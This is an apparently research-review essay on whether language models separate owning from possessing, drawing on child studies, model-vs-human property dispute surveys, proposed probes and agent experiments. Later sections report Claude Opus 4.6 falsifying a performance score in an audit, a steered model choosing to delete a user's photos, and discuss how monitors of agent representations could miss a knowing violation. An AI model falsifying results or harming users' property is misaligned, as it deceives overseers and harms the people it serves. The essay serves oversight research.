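English often uses the same words for owning a thing and having it. *Adposition and Case Supersenses v2.6* (2017), guidelines for labelling English text, puts "Mary's delivery truck", a company truck that Mary drives for work, in the same category as a family's house. In *Xapagy*, Bölöni (2011) described a story-following program that allows each word only one meaning, so he had to replace "has" with several hand-written relations. Little Red Riding Hood "holds" a basket, while Mary "legally owns" a little lamb. A language model has to learn the difference from text in which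 "has" covers both.

### Two rules that a test has to defeat

Stories about loans and thefts usually begin with the owner, so a model that names the first holder as the owner will get them right, while one that names the last holder will fail. Some children also appear to lean towards naming the first holder. Noles and Keil (2019), in *Exploring the first possessor bias in children*, told short stories to groups of 20 people and asked who owned the item at the end. The table shows how many chose the first holder.

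| Event | Ages 7 and 8 | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | 95% | 100% |
| Stealing | 95% | 95% |
| Losing (two stories) | 90% and 95% | 85% and 75% |
| Throwing away | 75% | 5% |
| Giving | 65% | 5% |
| Selling | 45% | 0% |

The children answer much like adults about loans and thefts. Their answers clearly differ from adults' when the owner gives up the item on purpose, by giving it away, selling it or throwing it out. Correct answers about borrowed bikes would likewise be weak evidence that a model separates owning from having, unless the model was also asked matching questions about sold bikes.

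Losing something and throwing it away are useful to compare because the item moves in the same way in both. In *Who Is the Rightful Owner?*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2018) told Chinese preschoolers and adults about a child who forgets a toy on a bus and another who throws one away next to a bin. In each story, someone else picks up the toy. The researchers asked whose it was, who could take it home and whether the finder had to return it. All the adults sided with the finder of the discarded toy on every question. For the forgotten toy, they sided with the original owner on an average of 2.44 of the three questions. Questions about found objects therefore have less settled answers than questions about loans or sales, and a model that disagrees with some people about them is not necessarily wrong.

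### Working out owners from use

A household robot asked to fetch "my cup" needs to distinguish the cup's owner from someone who merely has it. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o logs of who had used each of 34 objects in a simulated home, along with each person's family role and occupation. Some objects had temporary users who did not own them. The system identified exactly the right owner or owners 98.8% of the time, and did better than rules that picked the last or the most frequent user.

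That figure overstates how much GPT-4o inferred on its own, because the robot could ask the family about objects it was unsure of and use their answers. Background knowledge also helped. Before any questions were asked, GPT-4o already strongly favoured the father, an office worker, as the laptop's owner. One of the system's errors was to assign the son's cup to the mother, which Hashimoto and colleagues attribute to guesses about other objects reinforcing a wrong one. The study shows that a model can use more than the last handover to identify an owner, but the cues it used were habits and family roles, which is different from understanding what the word "lend" implies about who owns an object.

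### Dividing disputed property

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns That?*, made the most direct comparison between models and people. They wrote 42 disputes of 13 types, covering how people acquire things, transfer them, look after them, make them from someone else's materials and divide them when a group breaks up. In one, A lends B a music box. B pretends to own it and sells it at a normal price to C, who suspects nothing. B disappears, and A finds the music box with C. Respondents divided 100 points among two to four claimants according to how strongly they thought each one owned the thing.

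The respondents were 108 people recruited in China and 24 model configurations, each of which answered every question five times. The models ranged from GPT-4o mini to 2026 systems such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, and were far stronger than those used in most studies of internal mechanisms.

To compare two answers $p$ and $q$, written as shares that add up to 1, Xiao and colleagues calculated how much of the total one would have to move to turn one into the other:

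$$d(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

Two people differed by an average of 30 points out of 100, as did a person and a model, while two models differed by only 17. The match between the first two figures doesn't show that models share human intuitions, because a model could produce it by giving answers in the middle of the human range. Suppose half of the people give Mary all 100 points and the other half give her none. Two people picked at random then differ by 50 points on average. A model that gives Mary 50 points matches nobody's answer, but it also differs from each person by 50.

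The models compromised more than people did. On a scale where 0 means that one claimant gets everything and 1 means an equal split, the models' answers averaged 0.788 and people's averaged 0.506. The models settled on one shared judgement in 28 of the disputes, and people did in 18. People split into distinct camps in 14 disputes, but the models did not in any of those.

The table shows the typical answer in several disputes. Where there are two figures, the respondents formed two camps.

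| Dispute | Points for | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| B believes a cottage is abandoned, lives there for years and looks after it, and the neighbours come to see B as the owner | The original owner | 89 | 45 |
| A digs up amber on a beach, a wave takes it before A can pick it up, and B finds it | B | 100 | 40 or 70 |
| A donor gives a piano for a music class that is later cancelled | The donor | 85 | 15 or 60 |
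| Someone forges a sword from another person's iron | The maker | 14 or 70 | 70 |
| One partner buys a tent that both use | The buyer | 51 or 100 | 70 |

In the cottage and piano disputes, models gave a larger share than people did to whoever had the thing at the end. They also gave a larger share to finders who kept ordinary lost objects for years. For the music box, neither models nor people agreed among themselves, but people's answers extended further towards A, the original owner. In disputes where others saw the later holder as the owner, models gave that holder 16 points more than in disputes where others did not, while people gave almost 4 points less.

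Models do not simply assign a thing to whoever holds it, so this result may not mean that they confuse having with owning. Only B picked up the amber, and people assigned all of it to B, but models assigned a large share to A, who never held it. Models also assigned the cottage's occupant 55 points rather than the whole cottage.

The instructions may explain some of the difference. Xiao and colleagues reminded people that "belonging to" someone meant being owned by them, not merely being possessed, used or looked after by them. The models' prompt mentioned ownership throughout but lacked this reminder. Running the models again with the reminder would show how much of their preference for later holders remains.

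Models' answers were furthest from people's on transfers, which here means unauthorised sales and gifts whose purpose falls through. The average distance between the two sets of answers was 0.509 for transfers and 0.336 overall, on a measure that is 0 for identical sets. Qwen 3.8 Max was closest to people overall, at 0.187. Xiao and colleagues chose cases without an obviously correct answer, so these gaps are not error rates. A model could distinguish borrowing from owning and still favour an innocent buyer over the person who lent the music box. The study is therefore better evidence of how models weigh competing claims than of whether they can answer the simple questions about Mary's bike. It also doesn't show whether a model would act on its stated judgements.

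### One sale in two wordings

"Buy" and "sell" make a simpler test because they describe one event from opposite sides. *Debugging Frame Semantic Role Labeling* (2019) recounts Charles Fillmore's argument that understanding such verbs requires knowing the scene behind them, with its buyer, seller, goods and money. *FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, 2026) tested whether models could tell which scene a verb evokes in different contexts, and several large models beat the human reference scores. But a model can recognise a commercial scene without working out who owns the goods afterwards.

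A test can combine the two wordings with a swap of the names:

- Mary sold the bike to Tom. Tom bought the bike from Mary.
- Tom sold the bike to Mary. Mary bought the bike from Tom.

A model should name Tom as the owner for both sentences in the first line and Mary for both in the second. But it could do this by naming the person after "to", or the first person if there is no "to". This rule fails on "Mary lent the bike to Tom" and "Tom borrowed the bike from Mary", where it picks Tom, the recipient, although Mary still owns the bike.

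Published evidence on pairs of inverse relations mostly concerns relations other than owning and having. Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, used 5,457 examples to test whether five small open models could name the relation between two entities in each direction. For a sentence about Niels Bohr and his son Aage, the expected answer is "child" from Aage to Niels and "father" from Niels to Aage. On one of the two datasets, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 24.7 in one direction and 67.3 in the other.

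"The relation from Aage to Niels" could also mean what Niels is to Aage, which is his father, so the gap does not show that the model was confused about who was whose father. Some prompts defined "father" as the male parent of the subject, which supports this reading if Aage is the subject. Asking "Who is the father?" would have avoided the ambiguity, just as "Who owns the bike now?" does for a sale.

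*An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2023), an older study, has a similar weakness. It told models to read "x has part y" as meaning that y has a part called x. GPT-4 did much worse than chance, and larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones. This shows that a familiar meaning can override an instruction, but "buy" and "sell" keep their usual meanings in a normal sentence. Neither study shows whether a current model names the same owner when a sale is described with "buy" as when it is described with "sell".

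### An experiment on holder and owner

No published probe or intervention appears to target ownership itself. The behavioural results fit a model that stores an owner for each item, but they also fit one that stores only the holder and the verb and works out the owner when asked. Telling these apart requires texts in which the owner and the holder vary independently. Each first sentence below can come before either "It is in Tom's shed" or "It is in Mary's shed".

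| First sentence | Owner | Holder if it is in Tom's shed | Holder if it is in Mary's shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary gave Tom the bike. | Tom | Tom | Mary |
| Mary lent Tom the bike. | Mary | Tom | Mary |
| Tom bought the bike from Mary. | Tom | Tom | Mary |
| Tom stole the bike from Mary. | Mary | Tom | Mary |

Researchers could test whether models separate owning a thing from having it by using sentences that differ only in the verb, such as "gave" and "lent" or "bought" and "stole". They would also swap the names, so that Tom owns the bike after "Tom lent Mary the bike" and Mary owns it after "Mary lent Tom the bike". Otherwise, a probe for the owner could just detect the word "lent". They would train one probe to identify the owner at the end of the text and another to identify the holder, using only "gave" and "lent", and then test both on "bought" and "stole" and on new names.

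The next step is to edit each relation separately. Write $v(o,h)$ for the average vector at the end of texts in which $o$ owns the bike and $h$ holds it, with T for Tom and M for Mary. The two directions to edit are

$$d_{\text{owner}}=\tfrac12\big[v(T,T)-v(M,T)+v(T,M)-v(M,M)\big]$$

$$d_{\text{holder}}=\tfrac12\big[v(T,T)-v(T,M)+v(M,T)-v(M,M)\big]$$

Each subtraction in the first line compares texts with the same holder, so what remains should reflect the owner. The second line does the reverse. If the two directions overlap, researchers can subtract the shared part before using them. Shifting the model's activations along the owner direction as it reads about a loan should then change its answer to "Who may sell the bike?" from Mary to Tom, without changing its answer to "Who has the bike?" Shifting them along the holder direction should change only the second answer. If both edits change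 both answers, the model probably has only one link between person and bike. If an owner direction taken from "gave" and "lent" also works after "stole", the model has stored something more general than the verb.

An owner probe might read information that the model does not use, like the removal signal that Tang and colleagues found at the box's number. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports similar results for toxicity and truthfulness probes in two small models. Disabling components that affected only the probe's score changed at most 25% of the outputs, while disabling components that affected only the output changed all of them.

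Researchers could score models' answers using the format of *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024), which pairs two contexts with two statements so that each statement fits only one context. "Tom may sell the bike" fits if Mary gives Tom the bike, and "Mary may sell the bike" fits if she lends it to him, so a model could not get both right by always preferring one name.

The owner edit might fail even in a model that answers every question correctly. CodeLlama-13B seemed to compute a box's contents only once the question had specified the box, and a model could handle ownership the same way. Researchers could check by putting the question before the text, or by replacing the vector at "lent" with the one at "gave" in the loan text. If replacing the verb's vector changes the answer but the owner edit doesn't, the model separates owning from having when it answers, but a monitor couldn't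 identify the owner before then.

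## From representing an event to foreseeing and heeding its consequences

"Who owns the bike?" is usually a question about something that has already happened. An AI agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as email, a file system or a payment service, has to work out the answer before it acts. Suppose Mary tells an agent to sell everything in her garage. The bike is there, but Mary sold it to Tom on Monday and he is collecting it on Saturday. For the agent to leave the bike alone for the right reason, three things have to go well:

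1. **State:** it represents that Tom owns the bike, although Mary still has it.
2. **Prediction:** it works out what listing the bike would change and for whom, namely that a buyer would pay Mary for something of Tom's.
3. **Choice:** it lets that prediction govern what it does.

Nearly all the experiments on boxes, binding tags and swaps concern how models represent a state. Predicting a state needs many of the same mechanisms, applied to an event that hasn't happened. A model's choices may not take its predictions into account, since it could predict perfectly that Tom would lose the bike and still list it for sale.

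The difference between giving and telling also applies to files, money and permissions. Mary loses something if the agent pays Paul from her account, moves her file to him or makes him the only administrator of her account, but she keeps her file if the agent only sends Paul a copy.

### Losing track of the state

An agent can get the state wrong just because it has too much to track. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) gave language-model agents three kinds of simulated task: moving objects between rooms and containers, finding a way through locked doors, and running tools that need each other's outputs. After every action, the agent updated a written record of its surroundings, which the researchers compared with the true state. They varied how many things the agent had to track and how many conditions had to hold before it could act.

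When moving objects, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, always succeeded with 5 things to track and never with 20 or more. In a finer scan, success dropped sharply at about 14 things for Haiku, 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama 3 70B.

The written record usually went wrong before the actions did. In 71% to 78% of the failed runs near the drop, the record stopped matching most of the true state before the agent first tried an impossible action. In nearly all the others, both happened at the same step. The median gap between the two was two steps.

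Song and Cai compare the drop to water boiling, but they chose the object-moving task for their main experiment partly because pilot runs had shown a steep drop there. They also conclude that stronger models fail later, which fits poorly with GPT-4o failing before its smaller version. The thresholds will not carry over to frontier agents. The order of events is the more useful finding, because a monitor can read a written record and check it against the real folder or account balance.

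### What a capable agent must be able to predict

An agent that reliably reaches distant goals must have learned something about how its actions change the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this for environments with finitely many states and fixed rules, where the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees the full state. They also assume that the agent is competent, meaning that for goals with up to $n$ subgoals, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

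Under these assumptions, one can estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another just by observing what the agent chooses when given different goals. The error of the estimate $\hat P$ is at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, a sales agent might have to commit, with its first move, to getting either at most 30 of its next 100 offers accepted or more than 30. A competent agent commits to the more likely outcome. If researchers repeat this with thresholds other than 30, the threshold at which the agent's choice flips reveals how often offers are accepted.

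For an optimal agent and an outcome with even odds, the error is at most 0.71 with two subgoals, which tells us almost nothing, and at most 0.10 with 51. For an outcome with a probability of 0.01, the limit with 51 subgoals is about 0.02, twice the probability. The agent could treat that outcome as impossible and still satisfy the theorem, so the guarantee is weakest for rare side effects. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the immediate result of its next action needs no such model.

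The theorem guarantees that Mary's agent represents Tom as the owner only if ownership is part of the state and the agent is good at goals that depend on it. An agent that only has to collect payments can do well without distinguishing Tom's things from Mary's. A real agent also doesn't see everything, since the sale to Tom may be recorded in an email that it never opens. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof shows that the agent's behaviour encodes a predictive model, but does not show that the agent uses one to plan.

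### Models trained to predict what happens next

Developers also train language models directly to predict the results of actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes two models from Alibaba's Qwen team that learned from more than ten million recorded interactions to predict a computer environment's response to an action, such as the output of a command or the next screen of a phone app.

The team tested how well various models predicted the responses in 2,170 real interactions. A separate model compared each prediction with the true response and rated it from 0 to 100 for qualities such as factual accuracy and consistency. The larger Qwen model's average rating was 58.71, up from 54.74 before its special training, while GPT-5.4 averaged 58.25 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 57.80. The best score was about 68 for software engineering but only 38 for web searches, where the response depends on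 pages the model has never seen.

Learning to predict also seems to make models better at acting. The team trained a smaller Qwen model to predict single responses without tools. Its scores then rose on all seven agent tests, including from 33.3% to 39.6% on terminal tasks and from 62.3% to 71.3% on calling software functions, which the prediction training had not covered. The baseline was the same model before this training, so some of the gain could come from extra training of any kind.

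A model may predict the next response perfectly without representing who loses what. In a Linux terminal, a command that deletes Tom's file normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so the correct prediction is an empty response. The loss becomes visible only if a later command lists the folder, and a plain list of file names does not show whose file is missing. Keeping track of such changes helps a model predict responses in long histories, but the scores do not separate this from predicting the format of the output.

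### Harm to whom

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) searched 25 open models, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters, for internal signals that depend on who suffers a harm. For each model, they took the average vector for sentences about physical, emotional and other kinds of pain, and subtracted the average for control sentences about things like fear, anger and harmless sensations. After some cleaning, this difference gave a "pain direction".

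They then ran 420 short conversations through the models and measured how far the vector lay along this direction just before the model's reply. In the table, 0 is a model's average over all the conversations, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Conversation | Pain direction | Fear direction |
|---|---|---|
| The user insults, rejects or threatens the model | +0.43 | +0.16 |
| The user describes their own suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 |
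| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 |

In all 25 models, activation along the pain direction was higher for attacks on the model than for the user's suffering. A J-lens readout lists active concepts but not their roles, so it could contain "hurt" in both cases.

These conversations differ in much more than who suffers, since an insult and a bereavement share few words. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with older word vectors that ignore context. The gap between attacks and suffering was 1.03 in the language models, but ranged from −0.44 to 0.30 with the word vectors. Kind remarks addressed to the model scored −0.03, so the word "you" cannot explain the whole effect, though being addressed may explain part of it.

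The most convincing control redirected 60 of the attacks from the assistant to the user but otherwise kept the wording, so "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". This cut the score's rise above the neutral conversations by about half. The two versions are close to a role-reversed pair, but the user is the attacker in both and only the victim changes. A user who insults themselves may also seem to be suffering, which lowers the score for a different reason.

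### What swapping the speakers controls for

In the original conversations, the target of an attack is the model, has the label "assistant" in the chat format, and is about to speak. Any of these could be what matters. To separate some of them, Tagliabue and colleagues first rewrote the attacks that made sense only for an AI, such as threats of a shutdown. They then swapped all of the user's and assistant's lines, so that the assistant insulted the user, and measured the vector just before the user's reply.

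After the swap, the score for attacks was +0.46, compared with +0.45 before. It should have fallen if the direction tracked harm to the assistant. The score for the other speaker's suffering was −0.52, compared with −0.62 before. The swap controls for the labels in the chat format, and the signal still mostly followed the person about to reply. However, before standardisation, the gap shrank to 77% of its original size in the median model, so the labels may have some influence.

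After the swap, the person addressed is still the next speaker, so the swap does not separate the two. Each conversation also keeps its content, so the swap does not control for the difference between insults and grief. Telling the model that it was a nurse, a talking dog or a teapot also made little difference. The gap fell to 22% when the researchers presented the conversations as dialogue in a book the user was writing.

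The paper's subtitle refers to self-directed harm, but the results fit harm to whoever speaks next at least as well. Tagliabue and colleagues consider this reading consistent with their tests but not established. Under either reading, the signal would not protect Tom, who isn't in the conversation when Mary's agent lists his bike. To find a general code for who harms whom, researchers would have to compare sentences like "Mary cheated Tom" and "Tom cheated Mary". A monitor would then need something like a propositional probe that also reads the relation.

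### Acting against what the model represents

The most direct attempt to separate what a model knows from what it chooses uses a much simpler world. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate a nine-by-nine grid to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each of 3,194 decisions, the prompt showed the whole grid and whether the agent held the key, so the model could not fail by forgetting as Song and Cai's agents did. The model wrote out its reasoning and then moved left, right, up or down.

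Probes read what the model represented about its situation before and after the reasoning. The table shows their accuracy on states not in their training data.

| What the probe reads | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent holds the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| The agent's exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| The agent's square, to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

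Guessing would find the exact square 2.6% of the time. The perfect score for the key is less impressive than it looks because the prompt contains the answer.

Next, Okcu and colleagues estimated how much the model valued each state. They looked for scores that best explained its moves, on the assumption that it tends to move towards states with higher scores. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. Write $v(a)$ for the score of the state that action $a$ leads to, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the states that the probes consider possible. For a chosen action $a$, the two main quantities are

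$$\text{belief-action gap}=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[v(a')]-\mathbb{E}[v(a)]$$

$$\text{value of knowing the state}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}v(a')\Big]-\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[v(a')]$$

Suppose a probe finds that Mary's agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to Tom owning the bike. Listing the bike is worth −10 if it is Tom's and +5 if it is Mary's, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Listing has an expected value of 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 5 = −7, which is 7 less than leaving the bike alone, so an agent that lists it has a belief-action gap of 7. Knowing the owner for certain would be worth only 1, because the agent could gain 5 in the one case out of five where the bike is Mary's. Uncertainty about the owner is therefore not the main reason for this mistake.

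The average gap in the grid fell from 0.467 when the model had to answer at once to 0.268 after reasoning, while the value of knowing the state rose from 0.214 to 0.314. So the moves fitted the decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less precise. Perhaps the last few tokens of the reasoning are mostly about the move and no longer about the grid.

The size of the gap is not very reliable. The estimated scores correctly predicted only 29.2% of the moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The researchers also fitted the before and after scores separately, so a gap of 0.1 may not mean the same thing in both.

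Their central claim is that the model represents information about states and their value more reliably than it acts on it. The strongest numbers come from another experiment, in a world with four rooms. Using the same internal vectors, the scoring method was right 96.0% of the time when trained to predict the best move, but only 45.4% of the time when trained to predict the model's own move. The vectors evidently contain enough information to work out a good move. But the best moves follow a consistent rule and the model's own moves may not, which would by itself make the model's moves harder to predict. The scoring method, like any probe, may also have learned part of that rule during its own training instead of reading it from the vectors.

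### When the choice forms

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose immediately. Its preference changed six times on average and then settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the model stated a decision in its reasoning, its preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens earlier.

New information about the grid rarely explained these changes. At each point, the researchers asked the model whether there was a wall in each of the four directions, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The model's preference changed 682 times, but any of these answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. The model's preference moved from a best move to a worse one in 161 cases, and all six answers were right in 66 of these.

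The model can therefore choose wrongly even when it answers correctly about its immediate surroundings. But knowing where the nearest walls are isn't enough to find the route to the goal, so many of these errors could be failures to predict where a move would lead several steps later. In the three clearest exceptions, the model walked into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly said that the way was blocked. Three cases are very few, though, and the model may have worked out the answer only because it was asked.

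Changing the written reasoning strongly affected the model's choice. When the researchers paired a prompt with reasoning from a different decision, the model gave that decision's move a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and its original move only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence that called the second-favourite move correct made the model switch to that move every time the one it would otherwise have chosen still had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases.

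Changing the activations had a much smaller effect. When the researchers pushed the vectors of the last 12 reasoning tokens along a direction associated with a particular move, the model made that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. Replacing all 12 vectors with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

This looks like another case of information that can be decoded but is not used. However, at those tokens the researchers could read well only how decided the model was, not which move it had chosen. The edits also left the earlier reasoning in place, often more than a thousand tokens of it, so the model could read its plan again. Okcu and colleagues accept that the model may use the information in ways their edits did not reach.

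### Switching off harm avoidance

Tagliabue and colleagues had more success with steering, and their task involved losses to other people. They first fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B, because the released version mostly answered that it had no feelings. Then they offered it two buttons and added the pain direction to its activations. The table shows how often the model chose the first option in each pair.

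| Choice | No steering | Random direction | Sadness direction | Pain direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos or their spam | 0% | 19% | 61% | 94% |

The steered model still answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly, compared with 137 without steering. It kept its general knowledge but stopped avoiding harm, so steering seems to have impaired only its choices.

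In another test, though, the researchers asked which button was better to press and, separately, which was worse. Without steering, the model always gave sensible answers. With steering, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of the prompts, which covered four harmful choices, including these two. Steering seems to have pushed the model towards naming the harmful option more than towards preferring harm. Nobody checked whether the steered model still represented the photos as the user's or foresaw the user's loss.

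The effect also occurs only within a narrow range of steering strength. Half the strength left most choices nearly unchanged, and one and a half times the strength made choices depend on which button came first. Without steering, the model never chose to delete the photos in 140 conversations with a hostile user. The experiment shows that a model can stop avoiding harm while keeping its factual knowledge, but not that this happens in ordinary use.

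### Why an incident does not reveal its cause

In an Anthropic audit, Claude Opus 4.6 went beyond what its task allowed by falsifying a performance score. The false score alone doesn't show why. The model could have misunderstood what the score recorded, failed to foresee that someone would rely on it, or foreseen this and carried on.

The same explanations apply if Mary's agent lists Tom's bike:

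| What failed | What happened inside the agent | What should prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| State | It still represented Mary as the owner | Telling it about the sale to Tom |
| Prediction | It represented Tom as the owner but did not work out what he would lose | Having it write down who loses what before it acts |
| Choice | It foresaw Tom's loss and listed the bike anyway | Different training, or no permission to sell without approval |

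All three cases produce the same advertisement for a bike, and even a remedy that works does not identify the cause. A reminder that Tom bought the bike supplies a fact, but it also suggests that the owner matters. In Okcu and colleagues' grid, one confident sentence could change the move whether or not it was true, so an agent might follow a reminder even if it already had the information.

In the audit, the J-lens readout of "manipulation" makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely, but it does not show whether the concept affected what the model wrote. Researchers would need to intervene on a representation of the person misled and see whether the model still falsifies the score.

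### How worrying this is

One can read these results as good news for oversight. Agents that handle long tasks well need good predictive models, and written reasoning brings their actions closer to what they represent. When an agent's record of the world breaks down, it usually does so before the agent tries something impossible. Okcu and colleagues found that the model's answers about its surroundings helped predict when a good choice was about to turn bad. On a measure where random guessing scores 0.066, a forecast based on the model's confidence and similar signals scored 0.273, and adding the answers raised it to 0.334. On this reading, the agent already has much of the information needed to protect Tom, and the task is to make sure that information is used.

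The same results look worse if we rely on the agent's knowledge as the safeguard. A monitor that checked only whether Mary's agent represents Tom as the bike's owner would raise no alarm when the agent sold it. Better prediction does not help by itself either, because an agent that can foresee Tom's loss can also foresee whether he will notice. As models improve, fewer incidents will come from agents losing track of who owns what, and a larger share will come from agents that know who the owner is and choose to disregard it.

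The worrying interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it so far comes from a small model in a grid and another model that researchers steered. Neither study measured both how an unsteered agent represents someone else's property and what it then does with that property. Until a study does, the safest protection for Tom is outside the model. If the sales system blocks any listing that lacks the registered owner's consent, Tom keeps his bike even if the agent misidentifies the owner, fails to foresee the consequence or ignores it.
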